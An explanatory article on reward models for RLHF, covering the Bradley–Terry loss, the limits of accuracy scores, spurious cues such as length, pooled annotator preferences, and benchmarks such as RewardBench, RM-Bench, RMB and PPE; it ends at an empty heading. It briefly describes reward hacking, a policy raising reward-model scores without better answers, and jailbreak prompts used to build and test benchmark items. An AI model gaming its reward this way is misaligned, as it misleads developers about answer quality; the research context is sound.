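# Reward-model benchmarks: what an accuracy score shows about learning human preferences

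## Reward models, preference pairs and the accuracy score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score that should reflect how good people would find the answer. Companies that build language models use reward models in place of human judges, because training a language model by trial and error requires judging every answer it tries, and no company could pay people to read them all. Instead, developers collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then use its scores to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, traces it from game playing and robotics in 2017 to text summarization in 2020 and then to InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model for following instructions.

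If a reward model gives high scores to the wrong things, training moves the language model towards those things. Researchers therefore test reward models beforehand, mostly by measuring how often they score the better of two answers higher. Leaderboards rank reward models by this accuracy score, and papers that propose a fix for some bias in reward models usually report the score as evidence that the fix did no harm.

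Many tasks no longer need a learned reward model because a program can check the answer, either by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or by running tests on code. These checks take almost no compute and give the same result every time, whereas *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a learned reward model as an approximation with flaws that training can exploit. Open-ended helpfulness mostly has no such check, so developers still use learned reward models for it. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes using automatic verifiers for checkable tasks and a reward model trained on human-style comparisons for the rest. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes the same division for a model that also handles images, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the systems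 whose developers report using a reward model for hard-to-verify tasks.

### Training on preference pairs

Developers train reward models on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) explains that some projects also ask annotators how strongly they prefer one answer, or have them rank four or more at once, but developers then convert the results into pairs. Language models can also supply the labels. GPT-4o labelled the 270,000 pairs in one of the two training sets used in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025).

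To get from pairs to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the answers and $r$ for the reward model's score. The probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

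The right-hand form contains the two scores only as a difference. Training looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable. In practice that means minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice, averaged over all pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\log P(y_{\text{chosen}} \succ y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x) = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}) - r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})}\right).$$

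If the chosen answer in a pair scores 2.1 and the rejected one 1.3, the difference of 0.8 gives the recorded choice a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) = 0.69$ and a loss of $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. With the two scores swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each training step adjusts the reward model's weights to raise the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gives the rejected answer, which is 0.31 in the first case, 0.69 in the swapped case and less than 0.05 once the chosen answer leads by 3. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin therefore contribute little, and most of the learning comes from pairs it gets wrong or only just gets right.

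Each label records which answer won but not why, so a reward model can lower its loss by using any feature that helps predict the winner, whether or not the annotator cared about that feature.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged. A program draws N answers to the same prompt, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Malik and colleagues used 16 answers per prompt when they tested reward models this way. The language model that supplies the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever the scores train or steer.

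Data filtering applies the same selection before training. In a method called rejection sampling, developers sample many answers to a set of prompts, rank them with the reward model, and put the top-ranked ones into a new training set.

In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Two common algorithms are proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and credits each answer according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

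Developers rarely let the algorithm chase the score alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities part. The policy $\pi$ then has to maximise

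$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right),$$

where the first term is the average score of the policy's answers and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The best policy's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's score, then divided by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. A large $\beta$ keeps the best policy close to the reference model, while a small one makes it put nearly all its probability on the top-scoring answers that the reference model could produce.

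Suppose the reference model gives the two answers from the worked example equal probability. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring answer 69% of the time, counting only these two. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value in Malik and colleagues' main PPO runs, the same score gap of 0.8 raises the odds to $e^{16}$, or almost nine million to one. A finite training run moves the policy toward these odds but does not reach them.

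If a reward model adds 0.8 to an answer for being long, the formula treats that bonus exactly like 0.8 earned by being correct. The result is reward hacking, in which the policy raises the reward model's score without making its answers better. Gehrmann gives an example that predates the present kind of reward model. In the 2010s, researchers trained text generators to maximise word overlap with a reference text, and the output scored well but did not read as fluent prose. Gehrmann connects the problem with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

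### Three kinds of reward model

The classic reward model design starts from a language model and replaces its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a scalar head, a layer that outputs a single number. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models of this type, all with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

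$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big],$$

so any policy corresponds to a reward, under which it would be the optimal policy. On putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ drops out, because it is the same for both answers to a prompt. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference model, and developers can train the policy on preference pairs with it directly. The finished policy then doubles as a reward model. An answer's implicit reward is high if the policy has become more likely to produce it than the reference model was. Lambert and colleagues test DPO models on this basis, by comparing the value in square brackets for the two answers, which requires access to the reference model as well as the trained one.

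A general language model can also act as judge. The evaluator prompts it to pick the better answer or score each one. Malik and colleagues tried both methods with each judge, asking it to pick the best of four answers or rate each separately, and reported whichever worked better. Judges and trained reward models overlap. The reward model in *Step 3.5 Flash* is generative and compares each answer with a fixed reference answer, but its developers trained it on preference pairs with a loss much like the one above. They also added a length penalty to keep answers from growing during training.

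### Accuracy and what it leaves out

Scalar heads, DPO policies and judges work very differently internally and score on different scales, but their accuracy can be compared. Accuracy is the share of test items on which the reward model scores the chosen answer above every rejected one. Random guessing gets 50% when each item has one rejected answer. Most items in RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) have three rejected answers, so guessing gets 25% on those.

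Benchmarks usually consist of several subsets, each covering one skill or kind of prompt, such as safety or mathematics. A reward model's aggregate score is the average of its accuracies on these subsets. Some benchmarks weight the subsets equally and some do not, and the same answers can produce different aggregate scores depending on the weights.

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. If one reward model scores a pair of answers 2.1 and 1.3 and another scores them 21 and 13, both get the item right, and if the second model's scores are always ten times the first's, the two have the same accuracy on every benchmark. But as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, two such models can still have different optimal policies, because multiplying all scores by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it. Accuracy also doesn't reflect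 the size of an error. A model gets an item wrong whether it scores the rejected answer 0.01 or 10 above the chosen one.

A second limit comes from the preference data themselves. If 5 is added to the score of every answer to one prompt, the differences between those scores stay the same, and so do the Bradley–Terry probabilities, the loss and the accuracy. Preference pairs therefore determine a reward only up to a shift that may differ from prompt to prompt, and collecting more pairs does not determine the shift. The shift does not affect best-of-N sampling, because all the candidates answer the same prompt, or the optimal policy, because $Z(x)$ in its formula absorbs the shift. It does matter when scores are compared across prompts. A developer who filters a data set by keeping every answer that scores above 2 may be selecting answers to prompts with a high shift rather than good answers.

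The main difficulty with accuracy is that a rule can score well without judging the quality of the answers. Suppose people compared 100 pairs of answers and chose the longer answer in 70 of them. A rule that only counts words and picks the longer answer would then be 70% accurate. That would look like a good result on some real test sets. Lambert and colleagues put the ceiling on two widely used sets of human preferences at between 60 and 70%, because annotators disagree too often for any reward model to do better.

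Length may be a spurious cue here, meaning a feature that correlates with the label in the data but does not itself make the answer better. Training on such pairs pushes a reward model to use length, because doing so lowers the loss. If the model scores all answers alike, its average loss is 0.69. If it learns only to add 0.85 to the score of the longer answer in each pair, the loss falls to 0.61, even though the model has learned nothing about the content of the answers.

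Real reward models do better than a word count, but their accuracy may also come partly from length. Two reward models could both reach 80% on these 100 pairs in different ways. The first could be right on all 70 pairs where people chose the longer answer but on only 10 of the 30 where they chose the shorter, which is worse than chance. The second could be right on 56 of the 70 and 24 of the 30, or 80% of each group. Someone choosing between them needs to know how much of each score comes from learned preferences and how much from length, and the accuracy score doesn't show this.

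## Deciding whose preferences count and which cues are spurious

What an accuracy score shows about a reward model depends on where the labels in the test set came from.

### What the labels record

Some labels record correctness, such as which of two solutions to a mathematics problem matches the answer key. High accuracy on such pairs shows that the reward model can tell right solutions from wrong ones, or has learned a cue that correlates with correctness. It does not show whether the model can predict which of two correct solutions people would rather read.

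Other labels record human choices, and high accuracy then shows that the model predicts what certain annotators chose under certain instructions. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of over 40,000 human-labelled comparisons. Annotators of programming answers were told to check whether the code had enough comments and followed established coding styles. A reward model that learns from these labels to favour well-commented code has learned what its developers asked for, but a developer who cares only whether the code runs might call the same tendency a bias.

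When a language model supplies the labels, high accuracy shows agreement with that model, including its mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4, which labelled two widely used preference sets, scores only 86.0% on RewardBench (the benchmark from Lambert and colleagues) and tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. GPT-4 also determined some of the labels for RewardBench's harder chat items, which gives reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences an advantage.

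Judging models on correctness rather than preference can change results considerably. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranked the same 18 language models in two ways. One ranking used benchmarks with known answers. The other used open-ended questions from users, with the answers scored by a reward model that the company LM Arena had trained on more than five million human comparisons. The rank correlation between the two (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.77 for coding, 0.57 for mathematics and 0.70 for a mix of specialist subjects. Part of the gap may come from the rankings using different questions. But even on the same open-ended questions, replacing LM Arena's reward model with a public one gave a ranking that correlated with the one from LM Arena's model at only 0.42, 0.62 and 0.35, respectively.

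### A definition of a spurious feature

A cue can only be spurious relative to a target. Lamparth and colleagues make this precise. Let $R(x,y)$ be the true reward, meaning how good answer $y$ to prompt $x$ really is by whatever standard the developer has chosen. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be a list of measurable features of the answer, such as length or politeness, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of prompts and answers on which the evaluation takes place. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious if, with the prompt and the other features held fixed, the expected true reward does not depend on it:

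$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\right].$$

Someone who already knows the prompt and the other features learns nothing more about the answer's quality from $\phi_i$. Lamparth and colleagues call every other feature structurally relevant.

Whether length counts as spurious depends on which other features are on the list. Suppose a prompt asks for the side effects of a drug, and an answer's quality depends only on how many it correctly names. Longer answers usually name more. If the list contains both length and the number of side effects correctly named, length is spurious, because among answers that correctly name four side effects, the 300-word ones are no better than the 150-word ones. If the list contains only length and politeness, length is relevant, because longer answers are better on average and politeness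 doesn't account for the difference. Lamparth and colleagues accept that, under their definition, a partly informative feature like length may count as relevant whenever it correlates with true reward on the evaluation data.

Whether a cue is judged spurious can also depend on the answers in the test set. Length may not matter among answers of 200 to 400 words but matter a lot once the set includes five-word answers.

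More preference data will not necessarily show which cues are spurious. If the longer answer in every training pair is also the more complete one, a reward for length and a reward for completeness explain the labels equally well, no matter how many pairs of the same kind are added. Separating them takes something from outside the data, such as an experiment that changes length alone or a set of labels that people trust. In practice somebody decides which cues are spurious, and Lamparth and colleagues note that anyone who sets out to remove a feature's influence has made that decision.

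### Is a taste for length a bias or a preference?

Many researchers treat the preference for longer answers as a bias. On this view, annotators often choose the longer answer because it looks thorough, but would not defend the choice if they read both answers closely. Training then exaggerates this preference. Lamparth and colleagues cite wordy policies, trained on rewards that correlate with length, as a recurring example of the effects of spurious correlations.

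The opposing view is that people have real tastes in length and formatting that a reward model should learn. A beginner may want every step of a calculation, while an expert wants the result. Removing the influence of length would then remove part of what made the answers good. Lamparth and colleagues list five published methods after which true reward fell in at least one reported setting, including a length correction by Bu and colleagues (2025).

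These views conflict less when the prompt is taken into account. Both sides would call it an error if a user asked for two sentences and the reward model scored a two-page answer higher because of its length, but both would accept a higher score for detail if the user asked for a detailed explanation. They still disagree about prompts that leave the length open. For those prompts, whether length should raise the score depends on whose preferences the developer wants to serve.

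*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark built around stated preferences. Zhou and Li took existing prompts in chat, writing, reasoning and safety, and had a pool of seven language models write four answers to each in different styles. Each style is defined by five scales (formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure) with five levels each, and any two of the four styles differ by at least eight steps in total. A language model then compared the four answers and, for each one, wrote a new prompt that only that answer would suit. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", the prompt for a terse, formal answer is a request for a precise legal definition, and the prompt for a casual, wordy answer is a request for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Every prompt also has two paraphrases, so each of the 1,097 items has four answers and twelve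 prompts.

Under this design, a reward model gains nothing from a preference that ignores the prompt. Suppose it always scores longer answers higher. It then ranks the four answers in the same order under all four tailored prompts and puts the right one first under exactly one of them, which gives 25%, the same as guessing. Its pairwise accuracy is 50%, also the same as guessing, because the longest answer wins all three of its comparisons, the next wins two, the third wins one and the shortest wins none, for a total of six out of twelve.

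Among the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested, the highest scores were 69.97% on pairs and 49.27% on picking the right answer out of four. A DPO policy from the Tulu 3 family of open models got 55.38% and 31.07%, not far above guessing, while a reward model with a scalar head from the same family got 62.68% and 39.26%. So these models respond to what the user asks for, but much less reliably than their scores on general benchmarks would suggest. The labels also have a weakness, because language models wrote the prompts and answers and did most of the checking, with people inspecting a random 20% of the items. The tailored prompts change the scenario as well as the style, so a reward model could gain some accuracy by matching the subject matter of the prompt and the answer.

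### Training on people who want different things

Most prompts don't say in detail what the user wants, and most preference sets pool the choices of many annotators without recording who made which. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences the annotator's choice but does not reach the reward model, including the annotator's identity, mood and understanding of the task.

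They prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on such data ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the average share of annotators who prefer it to each of the other answers. To see why, write $p(a,b)$ for the share who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$, and suppose that all pairs are equally common in unlimited data. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every answer $a$,

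$$\sum_{b \neq a} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}} = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b).$$

The left side is $a$'s expected number of wins under the model, and the right side is the number of comparisons it wins on average. An answer's expected wins rise with its score, so the answers that win most often across all comparisons get the highest scores.

A reward model that ranks answers by their average win rate can disagree with the majority of annotators. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, in that order, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each of the others 60% of the time. Answer B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most annotators prefer A to B. Its order B, A, C is also less accurate than A, B, C, since it agrees with 67% of the individual choices rather than 73%.

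How much an answer matters to each person can be more important than how many people prefer it. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' main example, a company trains an assistant for college applicants, and 80% of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, while the other 20% badly need to know about it. Suppose an answer that mentions the grant is worth 10 to a low-income user and 0 to a high-income user, and an answer that omits it is worth 0 to a low-income user and 1 to a high-income user. The average value is 2 with the grant and 0.8 without. But 80% of the comparisons favour omitting it, so the trained reward model scores that answer higher, by $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. On new comparisons from the same users, the model is 80% accurate, the highest accuracy any single ranking can reach, yet it is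 wrong for every low-income user.

If the grant information were worth only 2 to a low-income user, its average value would be 0.4 and leaving it out would be better overall, but every comparison would come out the same as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, however many it has. If hidden context only adds random variation of the same kind to every answer, the learned order does match the order of average values. The two can differ when some people have much more at stake in particular answers.

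Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested pooling on real data. In HH-RLHF, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic, annotators judged half of the pairs by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving harmful answers.

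| Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model is only four points less accurate on helpfulness than the specialist, but it still scores the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Helpfulness accuracy alone does not show this failure.

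As a remedy, the researchers had the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer, which is wider where annotators judged by different standards. Ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two versions, which had a helpfulness accuracy of 66.2%. This helps when the developer doesn't know which standard each annotator used, but it doesn't settle which standard should take priority.

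Telling a reward model whose views to reflect may not make it reflect them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared reward models with the opinions of demographic groups on controversial topics and found a poor match for several groups. Describing the target group in the prompt did not fix the mismatch.

### How far people agree with each other

Disagreement also limits how accurate a reward model can be. The clearest worked figures come from graphic design. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked panels of five professional designers to compare images from four image generators. The five agreed unanimously on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1% and split three to two on 46.6%. A designer picked at random is on the majority side with probability 1, 0.8 and 0.6 in these cases, so the average is

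$$0.173 \times 1 + 0.361 \times 0.8 + 0.466 \times 0.6 = 0.741.$$

Zhu and colleagues use this 74% as the ceiling for a model that imitates the panel. Whether a model can exceed it depends on what the test labels record. If each label is one designer's vote, a model that gives a single verdict per pair can match at most 74% of the votes, which it does by always siding with the majority. If each label is the majority verdict, a model could in principle score 100%, and 74% is only what a typical panel member achieves.

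Even that figure is inflated, because the calculation includes the designer's own vote when determining the majority. Five people tossing coins would split five to nothing in 6.25% of cases, four to one in 31.25% and three to two in 62.5%, and the same formula would give them 69%. A stricter calculation compares each designer with the other four. Unanimous pairs still contribute 1 and four-to-one pairs 0.8. In a three-to-two split, the two designers in the minority each face three opponents and one ally, while the three in the majority each face a tie. If ties count as half, these pairs contribute 0.3, and the total falls to 60%, compared with 50% for coin-tossers.

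Designers may disagree because they apply a shared taste inconsistently or because they belong to camps with opposite tastes. To test this, Zhu and colleagues looked for cycles, in which the majority prefers the first image to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Random votes on four images would produce a cycle for 21.1% of prompts. On the nine criteria that the designers judged, the rate was between 6.2% and 15.0%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that there are no camps, but a low rate of cycles doesn't rule them out. If five designers belong to two camps, each with a fixed ranking, one camp has at least three members and its ranking wins every vote, so no cycle appears. Agreement between individual designers is better evidence. In the panel that judged aesthetics, the pair who agreed least included the same designer on all five criteria, and the other panel had a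 similar outlier. This looks more like one unusual rater in each panel than two camps.

For text, published agreement rates depend heavily on how the data was filtered. Lambert and colleagues' ceiling of 60 to 70% reflects frequent disagreement, whereas Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for their comparisons, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings per item, kept the three closest to each other, and dropped the item if those three were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. They did this to remove careless ratings and overly subjective tasks, but it also removes many of the prompts on which careful people want different things. A high score on data filtered this way is therefore little evidence of how well a reward model handles those prompts.

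Li and colleagues' statistical model matched 68 to 81% of clear-cut comparisons, depending on the subject. They describe this as comparable to how often LM Arena's reward model, which was trained on far more data (five million comparisons), agrees with new human choices. Even with that much data, a substantial share of human choices could not be predicted from the prompt and the answers. An accuracy of 75% may be close to the limit on single human votes, but on mathematics problems with known answers it means that the model got a quarter of the items wrong.

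### One user as the target

A developer can avoid pooling preferences by judging answers against a single user's wishes. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this with 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes from a different user and has a list of points that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash used the list to write a chosen answer and wrote a rejected answer that avoided the listed points.

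Ma and colleagues wanted the two answers to differ only in personal fit. Human raters scored them from 1 to 5. The chosen answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 on fit across the three subjects, and the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. Both kinds scored above 4 on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but the chosen answers were still ahead by 0.27 to 0.67 points on all three. A reward model could therefore pick many of the chosen answers on general quality alone.

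Gemini 3 Flash was again the best model, reaching 75.94% on lifestyle questions and slightly less on the other subjects. In these tests the models were given only the question and the answers, so their accuracy can't come from knowing the user. Ma and colleagues attribute it to overlap between what individual users want and what most people would want. When given the user's list of wishes, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 97.78% and 99.09%, so the labels are consistent and the missing information accounts for most of the gap. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Having a separate model first turn those questions into a list of likely wishes recovered the lost accuracy and often increased it further.

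Ma and colleagues also tested whether style predicts the chosen answer. They trained simple classifiers on features with almost no content. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and got 61.4 to 65.0% right, depending on the subject. The other used five measurements, including the number of tokens (words or word pieces) and the average sentence length, and got 62.4 to 64.9%. Ma and colleagues take these results as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, since neither classifier got beyond 65%. But guessing gets 50%, and several of the reward models scored between 60 and 65% on the arts questions, no better than the function-word classifier. Unlike the reward models, the classifiers were trained on this benchmark's own answers, so the comparison doesn't prove that the reward models use style. Still, a score of 65% on this benchmark is weak evidence that a reward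 model uses anything more than style.

In another test, a language model reworded all the answers without changing their meaning. The accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, which suggests that they do not depend on particular phrasings. The result is less convincing because Ma and colleagues don't report the style classifiers' accuracy on the reworded answers, so it is unclear how much of the stylistic difference survived. The starting accuracies also don't match the main results. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model starts at 62.0% in this test but averages 68.5% in the main one, a gap about three times the largest change from rewording. Ma and colleagues also report that their benchmark predicts the quality of trained policies better than earlier personalized benchmarks do.

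### Social norms as the target

Developers sometimes want a reward model to meet a standard that annotators may not share, such as not favouring stereotypes. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (first released in May 2026 as *Misaligned by Reward*), Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) turned existing tests of social behaviour into answer pairs. They ran these on 27 reward models and studied five of them closely.

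The source data provide a right answer for some of these tests. The five models chose the safe answer over the unsafe one in 84 to 92% of pairs, and the action that follows a social norm in 88 to 95%. They scored 70 to 75% on a set of ethical judgements, but that result depended partly on the wording of the prompt. INF-ORM-70B, which had the highest RewardBench score of the five, got 41.7% on one group of questions that asked it to pick the more pleasant of two situations. It got 69.3% when the prompt said explicitly that a pleasant situation was wanted.

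Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested for stereotypes using StereoSet, where a short context can continue with a stereotype or with its opposite. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored the opposite higher in 49% of pairs, close to an even split, because opposite tendencies cancelled out in the average. The figure was 57% for race and 60% for religion, but 42% for professions and 36% for gender. Of the 16 models in the study trained specifically as reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none favoured the reverse.

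Another test, WinoGender, changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's occupation. Using it to test for bias means deciding that the pronoun is a spurious feature, so a score difference in either direction counts as a fault. ArmoRM, another of the five models, scored "he" and "she" almost equally on WinoGender but had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five on StereoSet, so a developer who used only WinoGender would have missed this bias.

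Avoiding stereotypes can also conflict with other aims, such as preferring text that fits the context. Four of the five models scored a stereotypical continuation that fit the context higher than an unrelated sentence in 87 to 95% of pairs. InternLM2-7B, which avoided stereotypes most, scored the unrelated sentence higher in 56% of pairs. This model's apparent trade-off depends on how the prompt words the task. When explicitly instructed to continue the text, it behaved like the other four and also began to favour stereotypes slightly.

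Across the 24 models with published RewardBench results, the benchmark score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on the tests that have right answers. Its correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race, 0.52 for religion and −0.37 for gender, though the gender correlation was not statistically significant. The correlations for race and religion disappear among reward models built on the same family of language models, so they probably reflect which base model a developer started from. A developer therefore can't use RewardBench scores to find a reward model free of gender stereotypes.

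## Choosing a benchmark and reading its average

A developer who has decided what a reward model should learn needs test items whose labels reflect that target. The main general benchmarks differ in where the answers come from, who or what decides which answer is better, and how many answers each item includes.

### RewardBench

Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench in March 2024, with 2,985 pairs in four sections. The 358 Chat pairs take their prompts and answers from existing chat tests, and mostly compare a strong language model's answer with a weak one's. In 100 of them, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answer and Alpaca, a small early open model, wrote the rejected one. Most of the 456 Chat Hard pairs come from a test designed to fool language models acting as judges, with rejected answers that look good but respond to a slightly different request. In most of the 740 Safety pairs,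 the chosen answer refuses a dangerous request, but in 250 it answers a harmless prompt that contains an alarming word. The 1,431 Reasoning pairs compare correct code with buggy code, or a reference solution to a mathematics problem with a language model's wrong attempt.

The published total also includes older test sets of human choices, at half the weight of a section. The best model in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM, had 96.9% on Chat, 76.8% on Chat Hard, 92.2% on Safety, 97.3% on Reasoning and 74.3% on the older sets, which gives

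$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = 89.0.$$

Without the older sets, the same answers would have earned 90.8.

The best reward models have since passed 95% on RewardBench, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes scores on it as close to saturation. At that level, two good models differ on only a few items, and some of those may be mislabelled. RewardBench is still useful for quickly checking that a new reward model isn't broken and for comparing results with older papers.

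### RM-Bench

When a strong model writes the chosen answer and a weak one the rejected answer, a reward model can get the pair right by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by having GPT-4o write both answers, except for harmful answers, which came from an uncensored open model.

The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in four parts. For chat (129 prompts), GPT-4o answered factual questions and then, under a jailbreak prompt, produced copies with factual errors. Human annotators checked both versions. In one example about Schrödinger's cat, the wrong answer differs from the right one only in replacing "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer. For mathematics (529) and code (228), Liu and colleagues sampled many answers per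 prompt and used the known result or unit tests to find a right one and a wrong one. The safety part (441) has harmful requests and harmless ones that sound harmful.

Every answer then comes in three styles. GPT-4o's normal output is detailed and uses Markdown, the markup for headings, bullets and bold type. A second version has the same text without Markdown, and a third is a short summary. Three chosen and three rejected versions give nine comparisons per prompt. These are the accuracies of a reward model called FsfairX on the chat prompts:

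| | Rejected: concise | Rejected: detailed | Rejected: detailed, Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chosen: concise** | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| **Chosen: detailed** | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| **Chosen: detailed, Markdown** | 100.0% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal, where both answers have the same style (72.1% here). Easy accuracy is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the right answer has the richer style (93.3%). Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong answer has the richer style (18.6%). FsfairX picks the right answer fairly often when both answers are short, but less than 4% of the time when the wrong answer is detailed and the right one is short.

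RM-Bench suits a developer who wants to know whether length or Markdown outweighs correctness in a reward model's scores. It is a much tougher test of this in chat than elsewhere. Concise chat answers average 40 tokens and detailed ones about 350 to 400, whereas concise and detailed correct answers average 319 and 500 tokens in mathematics, and 503 and 628 in code. Hard accuracy in code is therefore weak evidence of how the model treats large differences in length.

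### RMB

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) aims for breadth, with about 3,200 prompts from real users sorted into 49 scenarios. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of the scenarios, 37 concern helpfulness, such as translation, summaries and role play, and 12 concern harmlessness, such as privacy, self-harm and weapons. Fourteen language models of varying strength wrote the answers. GPT-4 listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then scored each answer on a five-point scale.

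Zhou and colleagues used the scores to build over 18,000 pairs, leaving out those with a gap of 2.5 points or more as too easy. They also made best-of-N lists, each with a winner and at least two answers that GPT-4 scored lower. A reward model passes a list only if it scores the winner above every other answer. On a sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4's labels agreed with human annotators 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness. A reward model with a perfect score on RMB would match all of GPT-4's labels, so it would agree with people about three-quarters of the time.

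### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) to measure agreement with people directly. Its first part has 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a prompt to two unnamed language models and vote for an answer. The comparisons include votes from 6,120 people, prompts in more than 121 languages, and answers from 20 language models. Frick and colleagues leave out ties when they calculate accuracy. They also use each reward model to rank the 20 language models and compare that ranking with the human one.

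The second part is about correctness. Frick and colleagues took questions from five public tests covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. They sampled 32 answers per question from one of four language models and checked each answer with the test's own program. They generally kept only questions on which 10 to 90% of the answers were right, which left 2,555 questions and 81,760 answers. To measure accuracy, they drew five pairs per question, each with one right and one wrong answer from the same model. The language models made these mistakes on their own, so the wrong answers are closer than planted errors to what a reward model scores in training. Length still helps predict which answer is right, though. On the coding questions, the longer answer is right only 31% of the time, so always picking the shorter one would score about 69%, higher than 14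 of the 15 reward models and judges that Frick and colleagues tested.

### RewardBench 2

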